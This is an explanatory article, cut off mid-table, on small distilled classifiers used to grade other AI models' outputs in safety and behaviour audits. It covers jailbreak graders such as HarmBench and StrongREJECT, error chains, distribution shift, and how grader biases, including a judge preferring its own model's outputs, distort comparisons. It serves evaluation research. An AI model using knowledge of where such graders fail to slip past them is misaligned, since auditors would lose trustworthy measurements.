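# Reliability of small distilled classifiers as graders of other AI models

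## What a distilled grader is and how audits use it

A distilled grader is a small model that scores the outputs of other AI models and was trained to imitate the judgments of a much larger model, called the teacher. The teacher labels thousands of outputs by whether they meet some criterion, such as complying with a harmful request, flattering the user, or claiming to have emotions. The small model trains on those labels until it can reproduce most of them with less compute. Researchers also call such models judges, autograders or evaluators, and "distillation" is the general term for training a small model on a large model's outputs.

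Auditors, meaning anyone who tests a model to report how it behaves, use distilled graders when they have more text than they can afford to have people or a large model label. Suppose an auditor has a million replies from a chatbot and wants to know how many of them claim emotions. People can label a few thousand. A prompted grader, which is a large model working from a written rubric, can label more, but labelling all of them may still exceed the budget. The auditor can instead train a small model, the distilled grader, on the labelled replies and run it over the rest. The accuracy of the final count then depends on how well the small model grades replies it never trained on, which may come from other models, answer other prompts and address other users.

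Some audits are this large. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the exchange risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two older OpenAI models, contains 1.24 million replies.

### From a written criterion to a trained grader

Building a grader starts with defining the behaviour it will grade. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built graders at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that may harm users psychologically. Before building anything, they fixed a written definition of what counts as each behaviour and what does not. Under their definition of claiming emotions, "I miss you" counts but "I'm happy to help" does not, because the second is a conventional pleasantry. They gave the same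 written definitions to the teacher and the human annotator.

The definition of a successful attack can by itself determine the result. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks that push models into harmful behaviour, counts a clear attempt as a success, so a keylogger script full of bugs still qualifies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) grades replies to the same sort of attack by how much they would help a wrongdoer, so the bugs would lower the script's score. Graders built on these two criteria can score the same reply differently without either being wrong.

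Next the developer needs outputs to grade, preferably from several models, since a grader trained on one model's prose may learn that model's habits instead of the criterion. To provoke each behaviour, Akpinar and colleagues generated 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios. They ran these mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and got 47,062 usable replies. They left out prompts that asked for role-play or fiction, so their graders had little chance to learn that kind of language.

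The teacher then grades every reply against each definition. In the Microsoft project, GPT-5.4.2 did this three times, and the majority verdict became the label. All three verdicts agreed for 86.8% of labels. GPT-5.4.2 did not reliably return verdicts for one behaviour, encouraging users to violate someone's privacy, so DeepSeek's model graded it instead. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. Each prompt targeted one of eight behaviours, and many prompts did not elicit it.

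Teachers can also give graded scores. Souly and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer three questions about each reply: whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was, the last two on a scale from 1 to 5 that they then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They combined the answers as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A reply that complies and is rated 5 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, which corresponds to a 4 on the five-point scale that the small model learned to predict. A refusal scores zero regardless of the other two ratings.

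Mazeika and colleagues chose training examples based on the small model's mistakes. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled 10,000 to 15,000 outputs from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models, classified them with both GPT-4 and the current small model, and kept the outputs on which the two disagreed. They then retrained the small model from its original public weights on everything they had kept so far.

The small model can be very small indeed. The simplest kind starts from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Akpinar and colleagues used embeddings of 3,072 numbers and fitted one logistic regression per behaviour. If *x* is the embedding of a reply, the grader computes

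*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

Here *w*·*x* is the sum of the numbers in the embedding, each multiplied by a learned weight, *b* is a learned constant, and *p* is a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for replies that the teacher flagged and close to 0 for the others. A penalty on large weights keeps a few odd examples from dominating. A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on the same embeddings, ranked the replies no better.

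An encoder such as DeBERTa is a larger language model, with a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that processes a whole text and outputs a category. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa on the data used to train four graders of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It came within about a point of the larger grader on one test set and fell far short on another.

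Most well-known distilled graders are generative language models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters that developers fine-tune (train further) on the teacher's labels. Developers can replace the model's output layer with a score head, which returns a single number, or keep the output layer and use one token (a word or fragment of a word) as the verdict. The HarmBench grader, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, outputs a yes or a no. The StrongREJECT grader, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2B, outputs a digit from 1 to 5, and its best version took six hours to train on one graphics card. With a yes/no token, developers can also compute a finer score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

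A grader's score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. Akpinar and colleagues first used a set of human labels to convert raw scores into probabilities, a step called Platt calibration. For the grader working alone, they chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false flags. For a cascade, in which the linear grader screens every reply and passes suspicious ones to the large model, they chose the highest threshold that still caught 90% of cases. Thresholds do not carry over from one grader to another. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, an essay on measuring the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, reports that Llama-3.1-8B was "almost unusably conservative" at a threshold also used for other judges.

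The last step is a test on replies that were not used in training. Near-duplicates of training replies can spoil this test, so Akpinar and colleagues kept all replies to the same underlying scenario on the same side of the split. The test labels need to come from people, because scoring the grader against the teacher's labels would count any mistakes it copied from the teacher as correct. One annotator supplied 2,959 human labels on 644 replies. The team used 70% of these to set thresholds and the remaining 30% for the final test.

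### Measuring a grader

Every common measure of a yes/no grader is calculated from four counts. The table below shows an invented test of 10,000 replies. According to human labels, 300 of them meet the criterion, so the prevalence (the true share of cases) is 3%.

| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Grader does not flag | 60 | 9,540 | 9,600 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

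The next table works out the measures for this grader and, beside it, for a useless one that never flags anything.

| Measure | Meaning | This grader | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 9,780 / 10,000 = 97.8% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of cases flagged | 240 / 300 = 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases left unflagged | 9,540 / 9,700 = 98.4% | 100% |
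| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 240 / 400 = 60% | undefined |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.67 | 0 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes the two, because when the cases a grader should flag are rare, a grader that flags nothing is still right almost every time. On the Microsoft training data, such a grader would have matched 97.3% of the teacher's labels.

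Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each flagged at their usual rate but at random. Here the grader flags 4% of replies and the human labels mark 3%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.24%. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.978 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.67. For the grader that never flags, chance agreement is 0 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.97 = 97%, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is zero.

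Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Give the same grader 10,000 replies with only 30 cases among them, and at the same sensitivity and specificity it flags 24 of the cases along with about 164 innocent replies. Precision drops from 60% to 13%, though nothing about the grader has changed. The figures that Akpinar and colleagues report for their linear graders on the human-labelled test, an average precision of 0.76 and sensitivity of 0.74, need reading with this in mind, because they had deliberately enriched the test with positives. (The large prompted grader whose labels had served for training scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the same test.)

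AUC measures how well a grader's scores separate cases from non-cases before any threshold is applied. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false flags. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A grader with a high AUC can still give bad verdicts if its threshold is poorly chosen.

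A grader is well calibrated if, among replies to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% are cases, and likewise for other probabilities. In the invented test, 60% of the 400 flagged replies are cases, so a calibrated grader would have given them an average probability of about 0.6. An average of 0.9 would mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and observed frequency across bins of replies with similar scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise.

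### What auditors gain

Cost is the usual reason for using a distilled grader. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels for 1,361 replies, about $1.84 each, with five annotators scoring every reply. GPT-4 Turbo, the teacher model, supplied 24,720 labels for about $500, or two cents each. At those rates, grading a million replies would cost $1.8 million with people and $20,000 with the teacher. Large models have become much cheaper since. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, puts the price of grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 at around $15, or about $2,100 per million.

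An auditor who needs to check one criterion once might well pay that and skip distillation. But grading every reply in WildChat for eight behaviours, with three votes on each, takes nearly 30 million verdicts. That costs about $64,000 at Ai2's price, and the auditor pays again for each new version of the audited model. A linear grader needs one embedding per reply, however many behaviours it scores.

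Speed gains are less certain. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that its 7-billion-parameter grader compared 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight high-end graphics cards. At that rate, a million pairs would take ten hours. But the StrongREJECT grader, running on a single card, was only about as fast as the prompted grader running through a commercial service.

Some auditors care most about repeatability. If a company updates or withdraws the model behind a commercial service, earlier audits that used it can't be rerun. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) lists this "uncontrolled versioning" among its reasons for building an open grader, and also objects to leaving evaluation to for-profit companies. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a static grader because commercial models "can change under the hood without warning". Anyone can rerun a grader whose weights are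 published, and can check which models' outputs and whose verdicts it was trained on if the training data is published. Running a grader locally also keeps users' conversations off other companies' servers.

A grader doesn't have to be distilled to have these benefits, and distillation doesn't always secure them. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* recommends an open-weight judge pinned to one version, and a large prompted model with public weights would also qualify. The Microsoft linear graders run on embeddings from a commercial OpenAI model, so their fixed weights are useful only as long as OpenAI offers that model. Freezing a grader also makes its errors as repeatable as its correct verdicts.

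### Auditing and blocking

Companies also run small classifiers inside live products to block replies that break the rules. The software can look identical to an audit grader, but the two uses differ in which mistakes are acceptable.

A filter acts on one reply at a time, so each false flag denies somebody a legitimate answer and each miss lets a bad reply through. The invented grader above would withhold 160 harmless replies in every 10,000, which few products could accept. An auditor instead wants a rate, or a difference between two models. In HarmBench, the main figure for an attack is its success rate, which is the average of the grader's verdicts, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An auditor who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the 4% of replies it flags to the 3% that are actually harmful. Uneven errors can ruin an audit, though. If a grader over-flags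 one model's style, it does no damage as a filter in a product that runs another model, but it can produce a false difference when an auditor compares the two.

Filters and audits often use different criteria as well. A filter has to recognise objectionable text, while an audit of harmful compliance has to establish whether the reply did what the user asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested several classifiers, including Llama Guard, Meta's open model for screening conversations, on three kinds of awkward output. Llama Guard was right on 99% of harmless paragraphs, 73% of harmful replies that belonged to a different request, and only 51% of replies that opened with a refusal and then complied. Its errors on the mismatched replies are failures only for grading, because harmful text on the wrong subject does not show that the attack worked, but a filter should still block it.

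OpenAI's moderation service, another filter, did worse when Souly and colleagues used it as a grader. On replies that people had rated at least somewhat harmful, its scores were off by an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of attack methods had a correlation of −0.10 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

Other evidence is more favourable to filters. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate (2026)*, two of its authors labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements. On the 132 that they could class clearly as safe or harmful, Llama Guard matched the human label 102 times and GPT-4o 103 times. They had chosen replies on which automatic graders tended to disagree, so neither figure estimates ordinary accuracy, but the filter did about as well as a much larger prompted grader on hard cases. A filter may therefore be a usable audit grader, but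 the auditor has to test it on the audit's own criterion to find out.

The Microsoft graders have the reverse mismatch. Affectionate replies may be harmful when repeated over weeks, even if one alone might be benign, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating any single flag as evidence of harm to a user. Their graders are much better suited to counting and tracking such behaviour than to blocking it.

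### The first fine-tuned graders

The early fine-tuned graders date from 2023 and judged the general quality of answers; graders for safety came later. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, trained Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 verdicts from GPT-3.5, after discarding any that changed when the two answers swapped places. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers from 11 open models to 100,000 questions. For Prometheus, GPT-4 generated nearly all the training data, including the labels. Starting from 50 rubrics written by the researchers, it produced 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 answers, each written to merit a particular score from 1 to 5. Prometheus therefore learned to recognize bad answers from GPT-4's imitations, while PandaLM and JudgeLM learned from weaker models' real failures. All three teams reported results close to those of the large models they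 hoped to replace, mostly on tests that resembled the training data.

In 2024 the method was extended to safety testing with the HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders. HarmBench's grader was trained to copy GPT-4, whose instructions Mazeika and colleagues had tuned to match majority human labels on a validation set of 600 outputs. StrongREJECT's was trained to copy GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement between the two graders is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders would be, because 10,837 of the 14,896 replies in StrongREJECT's training set came from HarmBench's published outputs and both teachers belong to the same family of models. Both benchmarks remain in use, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators (2026)* includes their evaluators among the six it compares. Newer projects use the same method with newer models. For example, Ai2 trained an open grader of 8 billion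 parameters on 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5 to find critical errors in step-by-step instructions written by AI models.

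## What theory says about copied judgements

The cheapest way to test a distilled grader is to compare its verdicts with the teacher's on replies held back from training, since the teacher can label as many replies as the developer will pay for. But an auditor needs to know how often the grader agrees with people, and that rate can differ greatly from how often it agrees with the teacher.

### The chain of errors

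Suppose the grader and the teacher disagree on 10% of replies, and the teacher and the human labels disagree on 15%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the grader contradicts the human label exactly when one of these disagreements occurs without the other. When both occur on the same reply, they cancel out: the teacher is wrong, the grader gives the opposite verdict, and the opposite verdict is right. If *a* and *b* are the two rates and *c* is the share of replies on which both disagreements occur, then

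grader–human disagreement = *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

The overlap *c* can range from zero to the smaller of the two rates. With no overlap, the grader disagrees with people on 10 + 15 = 25% of replies. If every departure from the teacher corrects a mistake, *c* is 10% and disagreement falls to 5%. If the two kinds of error are independent, *c* is 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% and disagreement is 22%.

A developer who reports 90% agreement with the teacher has therefore reported only *a*. Measuring *b* and *c* requires human labels. Even if a better copy reduced *a* to 2%, the grader would still disagree with people on 13% to 17% of replies. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 prompted graders. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, scores fell by 33 to 41 points when they replaced raw agreement with Cohen's kappa,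 which corrects for chance agreement.

A real grader's place in the range depends on the overlap, which can be calculated directly for one older experiment. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then trained an identical network to copy it. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and the two agreed on 86.5%. From these figures, the formula gives an overlap of 7.3%, so more than half of the student's departures from its teacher corrected a mistake. If the departures had been independent of the teacher's mistakes, the student would have been wrong on about 29% of reviews instead of 20%.

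Distilled students inherit mistakes from their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging? (2026)* compared classifiers of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in physics experiments. In all 30 pairings of student and teacher, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The distilled student also made far fewer mistakes than the other student on background jets that the teacher had correctly rejected. An auditor should expect both effects from a distilled grader.

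### How closely students copy their teachers

The rate *a* is not fixed either. It describes the replies in one test, and a student may follow its teacher less closely elsewhere.

Stanton and colleagues found that students could differ greatly from their teachers even on ordinary test data. On handwritten digits, a student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, their best training method reached only 86% agreement. Lack of capacity could not explain the gap, because it persisted when the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly.

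Giving the student more training examples helped it a little on new photographs but made it harder for it to match the teacher on the training examples. In a simplified version of the experiment, extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training set from 79% to 83%. Agreement approached 100% only when the student started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. A blend with 37.5% of the teacher's weights was enough, but 25% was not. When the student started farther from the teacher's weights, training settled on a different and worse solution.

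In one of their controls, students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as its own students did. Two competent classifiers will agree on most inputs because both are right. A grader's high agreement with its teacher may therefore reflect an easy test set more than a faithful copy of the teacher's standard.

Later experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation (2025)* again found agreement below 100%, but students that followed their teachers more closely gained more from distillation on small datasets. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation (2025)* found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation (2023)* found that students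 differ from their teachers in a characteristic pattern in most settings, on both training and test data, with exceptions in some language tasks. Most of these experiments involve photographs or generated text, and a yes/no verdict may be easier to copy than a choice among 100 categories. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a student will match its teacher on unfamiliar replies.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) proves that student and teacher give the same verdict whenever the gap between their scores is smaller than the teacher's margin, which is the distance between the teacher's score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a student's error of 0.3 leaves the verdict unchanged if the teacher's score is 0.9, but an error of 0.06 can flip it if the teacher's score is 0.55. A small average error is therefore not enough to ensure agreement if many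 replies score near the threshold, or if the student's errors grow on new data. The paper's distilled detector of reasoning errors had an AUC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on others, though it read the models' internal activations, which differ between models far more than their prose does. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes images on which student and teacher agree until a slight perturbation makes them disagree.

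In *Distillation Scaling Laws (2025)*, students that learned only from the teacher's top choice became calibrated to that choice and not to the true labels. If a grader is trained on yes/no verdicts, a score of 0.9 may therefore mean a 90% chance that the teacher would flag the reply. Students that learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities were calibrated to the true labels, which is a reason to keep those probabilities when the teacher provides them.

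### Two kinds of shift

An auditor usually applies a grader to replies that differ from its training data, and they can differ in two ways. In the first, the replies change but the right verdict on any given reply stays the same. For example, a new chatbot may write longer replies with more emoji, but "I miss you" still counts as claiming an emotion. Researchers call this covariate shift, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations (2019)* defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, unchanged.

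In the second form, the criterion changes meaning, so the same output deserves a different verdict. For example, HarmBench's grader would count the buggy keylogger as a success even in an audit of how much the code would help a criminal.

The kind of shift an auditor faces can depend on what the grader is given. "I miss you" may be a claim of emotion in an ordinary conversation and a line of dialogue in a role-play the user requested. If the grader is given only the reply, the correct verdict on the same text changes with the context. Adding the prompt turns the two cases into different inputs, each with its own fixed verdict, so the problem becomes covariate shift.

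Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that covers both kinds. If the source is the data on which a grader was trained and the target is the data on which an auditor uses it, then

target error ≤ source error + distance between the inputs + disagreement between the labelling rules.

When only the criterion changes, the distance is zero and the bound reduces to the upper end of the chain of errors. A grader with a 5% error rate, used where the right verdict has changed on 8% of replies, is wrong on at most 13% of them. When only the outputs change, the last term is zero, but the distance can be as large as 2, and a bound above 1 is uninformative. For a distilled grader, the last term is rarely zero even on familiar replies, because the teacher provides the source labels and people provide the target labels.

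Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, so Ben-David and colleagues derive a second bound. It uses a narrower divergence, which counts only the differences between source and target that could affect graders of the chosen type. An auditor can approximate this kind of divergence without any labels by training a classifier to tell old replies from new ones: the worse the classifier does, the closer the two sets are. The bound becomes

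target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single grader of that type could achieve. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 6%, the target error is at most 21% plus the sampling allowance.

That allowance is large for real graders. It equals 4√((2*d* log 2*m* + log(2/δ)) / *m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled replies from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* measures the complexity of the grader. For a linear grader, *d* is the number of weights plus one. The Microsoft project used embeddings of 3,072 numbers. For a linear grader using embeddings of that size, with a million replies from each side and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance is about 1.2, so even a grader that was wrong every time would satisfy the bound. The bound helps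 identify what an auditor should worry about, but it cannot certify a grader of this size.

The last term, λ, can be a problem even when the divergence is zero, because there may be no grader that does well on both source and target (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, adds that λ is generally impossible to estimate without labels from the target, and that in the worst case no bound can avoid it.

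Developers can do more if they know the criterion has kept its meaning. Suppose replies with emoji make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the audit. The developer can retrain the grader with each emoji reply counting four times and each other reply counting two-thirds of a time, so that the training data resembles the audit. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels (2019)* describes a guarantee for this kind of reweighting, which weakens as the training and target data become less alike. Reweighting fails completely if the training data contains no emoji replies, because no weight can make up for missing examples. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift (2022)* proves more generally that, without information about the target, any way of representing the data that helps on one target does worse than a constant answer on infinitely many others. An unchanged criterion offers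 no protection on kinds of reply that training never covered, because it does not constrain the right verdicts for them.

In a newer line of theory, a learning algorithm can refuse to classify the test data. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift (2025)* receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, then either rejects the test data as too different or returns a classifier with a proof that its error is nearly as low as possible. The guarantee needs no assumption about the test data, but the algorithms run efficiently only for certain training data and simple classes of model. Stavropoulos tightens such guarantees by removing a term for the best achievable training error, but λ remains. Refusal would be useful in a grader, mainly for the first kind of shift. No method that examines only the outputs can detect a change in the criterion if the outputs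 stay the same.

### From verdicts to reported rates

A grader flags some true cases and some innocent replies, which together give

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

If a grader has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, and 10% of a model's replies are true cases, the grader correctly flags 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of all replies and wrongly flags 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The audit therefore reports a rate of 13.5%, and precision is 9 / 13.5, or 67%. The next table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

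| True rate | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

A model that never shows the behaviour still gets a reported rate of 5%. At a true rate of 1%, the reported rate is almost six times the true one, and an auditor who reads the flagged replies will find more than five false flags for every real case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reported and true rates are equal at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is one third. A grader overstates rates below that point and understates rates above it. For rare behaviour, specificity largely determines the reported rate. Raising this grader's sensitivity to 1.00 would increase the reported rate for the 1% model from 5.85% to 5.95%, slightly further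 from the true rate.

### Comparing two models

Many audits need only the order of two models, or the direction of change between two versions of one. For that purpose, errors of this size can be harmless. The flagged rate can also be written as

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + *J* × prevalence,

where *J*, known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the first term cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. The reported gap is then the true gap multiplied by *J*, and the order is right as long as *J* is above zero. With *J* = 0.85, true rates of 10% and 5% become 13.5% and 9.25%, a gap of 4.25 points instead of 5.

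Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers comparing models should choose graders by *J* or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks graders identically. Ordinary accuracy can favour the wrong grader. At a prevalence of 3%, a grader that never flags anything is 97% accurate but has a *J* of zero, while the grader above is 94.9% accurate and has a *J* of 0.85.

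The cancellation fails if the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models have a true rate of 10%, and the grader has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 on the first but 0.70 and 0.98 on the second. The first model's reported rate is 13.5%, as before. The second's is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 8.8%. The first model's reported rate is therefore about 50% higher than the second's, although their true rates are equal. Of the 4.7-point gap, 2 points come from the difference in sensitivity and 2.7 from the difference in specificity. The specificity difference is smaller but has a larger effect because it applies to the 90% of replies that don't show the behaviour.

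The grader's accuracy does not reveal this, because the grader is right on 94.5% of the first model's replies and 95.2% of the second's. A significance test does not reveal it either, because it measures only sampling noise. With 10,000 replies from each model, the false gap is more than ten times its standard error, and grading more replies would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

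Differences like these can arise even if the grader treats each kind of reply the same way. If it catches 95% of blatant cases and 50% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 on a first model with eight in nine cases blatant, and 0.70 on a second with only four in nine blatant. Safety training could plausibly produce such a difference by removing the crudest misbehaviour first, and the audit would then exaggerate the improvement. Lee and colleagues assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same while prevalence changes, since the same grader and instructions serve both datasets, but this example shows that sensitivity can change even then. Some graders may also favour particular models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* lists preference for a model's own outputs among the biases that distort comparisons, and a distilled grader could learn such a preference from its teacher.

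A much worse grader might have sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.80 on both models. It would be right on only 79% of replies and would flag 25% of replies from each of the two equally bad models, which is far too high but correctly shows a tie. If the second model's true rate were 5%, the grader would flag 22.5% of its replies, and the order would still be correct. For a ranking, equal errors across the audited models therefore matter more than high average accuracy. However, this grader halves the gap between the models and adds false flags, so the auditor needs about ten times as many replies as with perfect labels to detect the difference equally reliably. A distilled grader is cheap enough to run on those extra replies, but more verdicts would not remove a bias between models.

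Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two large prompted graders marked the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much better at marking Qwen's answers, with a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma for one grader, and 0.53 and 0.18 for the other. Correcting the results as if each grader's error rates were the same on both models widened the false gaps to 33 and 22 points.

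The warning signs were less obvious on the mathematics questions. One grader's *J* was 0.64 on Gemma and 0.67 on Qwen, a difference well within sampling error. Gemma was actually ahead by only 0.3 points, but the grader put it behind by 3.8 points, again with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are closer in accuracy, a smaller difference in the grader's error rates can reverse their order.

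## Agreement with the teacher and with human raters

Working out the chain of errors for a real grader requires knowing how often the grader agrees with its teacher, how often the teacher agrees with human raters, and how often the grader agrees with human raters, all measured on the same outputs. Ai2 has published all three rates for How2Judge, its open grader of step-by-step instructions.

### How2Judge and its teacher

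How2Judge checks instructions for critical failures, which are flaws serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. In one example, a model's instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned flat left out the 30-day period in which the co-owners may buy it first. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained the grader by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts about instructions from 14 models. They tested it on 200 other sets of instructions that three paid annotators had labelled.

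How2Judge matched GPT-5's verdict on 90.5% of the 200 items and the human majority verdict on 80.5%. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 83.0%. Together, these rates determine how often both graders were wrong on the same item.

| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Judge right | 154 | 7 | 161 |
| How2Judge wrong | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

How2Judge disagreed with its teacher, GPT-5, on 19 items, correcting a mistake on seven and introducing one on 12. In the notation of the chain of errors, *a* is 9.5%, *b* is 17% and *c* is 3.5%, so How2Judge disagreed with people on 9.5 + 17 − 7 = 19.5% of items. If its disagreements with GPT-5 had been unrelated to GPT-5's mistakes, only about three would have been corrections, and its agreement with people would have been about 77% instead of 80.5%. The film-review classifier of Stanton and colleagues was right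 in more than half of its disagreements with its teacher, compared with seven of 19 for How2Judge.

GPT-5 also made 27 of How2Judge's 39 mistakes. A perfect copy of GPT-5 would have avoided the other 12 but made seven mistakes that How2Judge avoided, and it would have agreed with people 83% of the time. Closer imitation could therefore gain at most 2.5 points on this test. Any larger improvement has to come from a better teacher or from human labels in the training data.

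Even the 2.5-point gap may be due to chance. If the two graders were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur more than a third of the time. With 200 items, How2Judge's true rate of agreement with such annotators could be between about 75% and 86%. That range covers all five large prompted graders that Chang and colleagues tried, which matched the human majority on 76.5% to 83.0% of items. The test shows that the small grader is roughly as good as large prompted ones on this material, but the sample is too small to rank them.

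The human majority found a critical failure in 98 of the 200 items, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa is 0.61 for How2Judge and 0.66 for GPT-5. How2Judge's errors are evenly balanced, with a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 81.4%. If those rates held in an audit, a model that never made a critical failure would appear to fail 19% of the time, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would look like about six.

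The annotators had also needed training. In pilot rounds, many of them marked any difference from a reference version as a critical failure, while others missed indisputable failures in fluent text. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows for any number of raters, was only 0.27. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training materials, added borderline examples, and kept the three candidates who did best on a qualification test. Alpha then rose to 0.59, and individual annotators agreed with the others on 84.7% to 88.5% of items, slightly above GPT-5's 83.0%.

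The 80.5% was measured under conditions that favoured the grader. The human majority came from three people chosen for how well they applied Ai2's definition. Chang and colleagues also screened out instructions that only a specialist could check, and the test items were of the same kind as the training data.

### A trained grader and three small prompted ones

An auditor who can run only a small model can use a distilled grader or prompt a small general-purpose model with a written rubric. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the two approaches on 596 replies to harmful requests, using the majority verdict of three annotators as the standard. The trained grader was HarmBench's, and the prompted graders were Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Each prompted model received a short rubric for judging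 whether the reply complied with the request.

The precision, sensitivity and accuracy in the table are Gao's, and the other two columns can be calculated from them. The human majority judged 270 of the replies (45%) to be harmful.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench grader | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 90.1% | 53% |
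| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 77.2% | 36% |
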